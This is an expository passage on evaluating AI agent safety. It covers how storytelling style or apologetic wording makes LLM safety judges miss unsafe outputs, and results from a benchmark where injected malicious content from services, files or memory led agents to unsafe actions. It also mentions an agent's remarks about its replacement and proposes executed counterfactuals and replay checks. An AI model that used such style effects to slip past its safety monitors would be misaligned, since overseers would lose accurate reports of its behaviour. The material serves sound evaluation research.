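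The style of an output can change how a judge labels it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote model outputs in a storytelling style, which had almost no effect on human labels. For three safety judges, however, the share of unsafe outputs missed rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. An instruction to answer as a story could therefore appear to reduce unsafe outputs even if it only made judges miss more of them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several judges reduced this effect but did not remove it.

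A judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) scored judges by the share of correct answers they accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, which is close to guessing. Correcting both models' biology results with the same error rates could put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence.

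The testers should therefore have people label random samples of outputs with and without the feature. The labellers should not see the judge's verdict, because it could influence them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own labelling. If the effect disappears in a large enough set of human labels, the analyst should withdraw the claim. A quicker preliminary test is to edit the outputs instead of the prompts. In the example, the testers could delete the agent's remarks about its replacement and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

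Using a second judge is also worthwhile. On 141 responses from a safety benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* attributes 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score to the choice among three judges, and another 16.7% to their disagreements about particular responses. A judge that is stricter about everything may have little effect on the difference between two versions of a prompt. Disagreement about particular responses matters more if those responses share the reported feature.

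### Claims about an agent's history

An agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, and analysts often explain the failure by reading the record of the run and naming an earlier event as the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that this method cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run.

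ActBench contains 24,000 agent runs on 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and one containing malicious content. Responses from online services delivered the content that led to 84.9% of unsafe actions, but they were also the delivery channel in 84.6% of the task pairs that researchers could classify. Their share of unsafe actions therefore mostly reflects how the benchmark's designers distributed the tasks, and doesn't show that this channel is more dangerous than the others.

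Agents acted unsafely at similar rates per run, 57.9% when a service delivered the content and 56.5% when it came from local files, memory or tool descriptions. Adjusting for the type of harm and the attack method gave an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore consistent with services being more dangerous, less dangerous or no different.

A *negative control*, a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent, revealed a further problem. On the harmless versions, agents failed 13.5% of the time in the service tasks and 8.8% in the others, so the two groups differed even without malicious content. When the team counted only runs where the agent demonstrably saw the content, the ranking reversed, with unsafe actions in 58.5% of service runs and 65.8% of the others. But the team could locate the moment the agent saw the content in 97% of service runs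 and only 69% of the others, just below the 70% minimum it had set, so it declared the measurement unusable.

#### Running the alternative

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for *executed counterfactuals*. The analyst saves the agent's environment partway through a run, changes only the history the agent sees, and lets it continue. Comparing these continuations with others from the unedited history shows whether the change matters. The analyst can:

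- correct an earlier mistake in the history
- attribute the same text to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself
- substitute harmless text of the same length
- insert an error that did not occur

Asking a language model to predict an edit's effect is a weak substitute for making the edit and rerunning the tested model. Karvonen and colleagues gave models the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the tested model's behaviour. Three tools for interpreting the tested model's internal activity did not improve the predictions.

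Editing the history does not change the environment. If the inbox agent had deleted a message by mistake, a corrected history would describe a message that no longer exists. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the analyst would have to restart from before the deletion.

Restoring a saved environment can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and saving it made all 24 match the original run. The mismatches never changed the final grade in this test, and their effect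 on a language model agent is unknown.

#### The proposed reporting standard

Under the proposed standard, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should report an experiment on that case with the suspected cause removed, replaced or attributed to another source, or use a method that others have validated against such experiments. They should also report a *replay certificate*, a measurement of how closely runs from the restored state match a separate reference run with the history unedited.

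An analyst needs identical replay to support a claim about one particular sequence of actions, but this may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. If the claim is about the failure rate, the replays only need to have the same distribution of outcomes, so the analyst can compare many continuations with and without the edit.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied the full standard, and saving and restoring environments adds work. The standard is most useful for explaining individual failures in long runs. If the inbox testers want to know whether goal conflicts raise the failure rate in general, they can randomly decide before each run whether to include a conflict, without restoring any environments.
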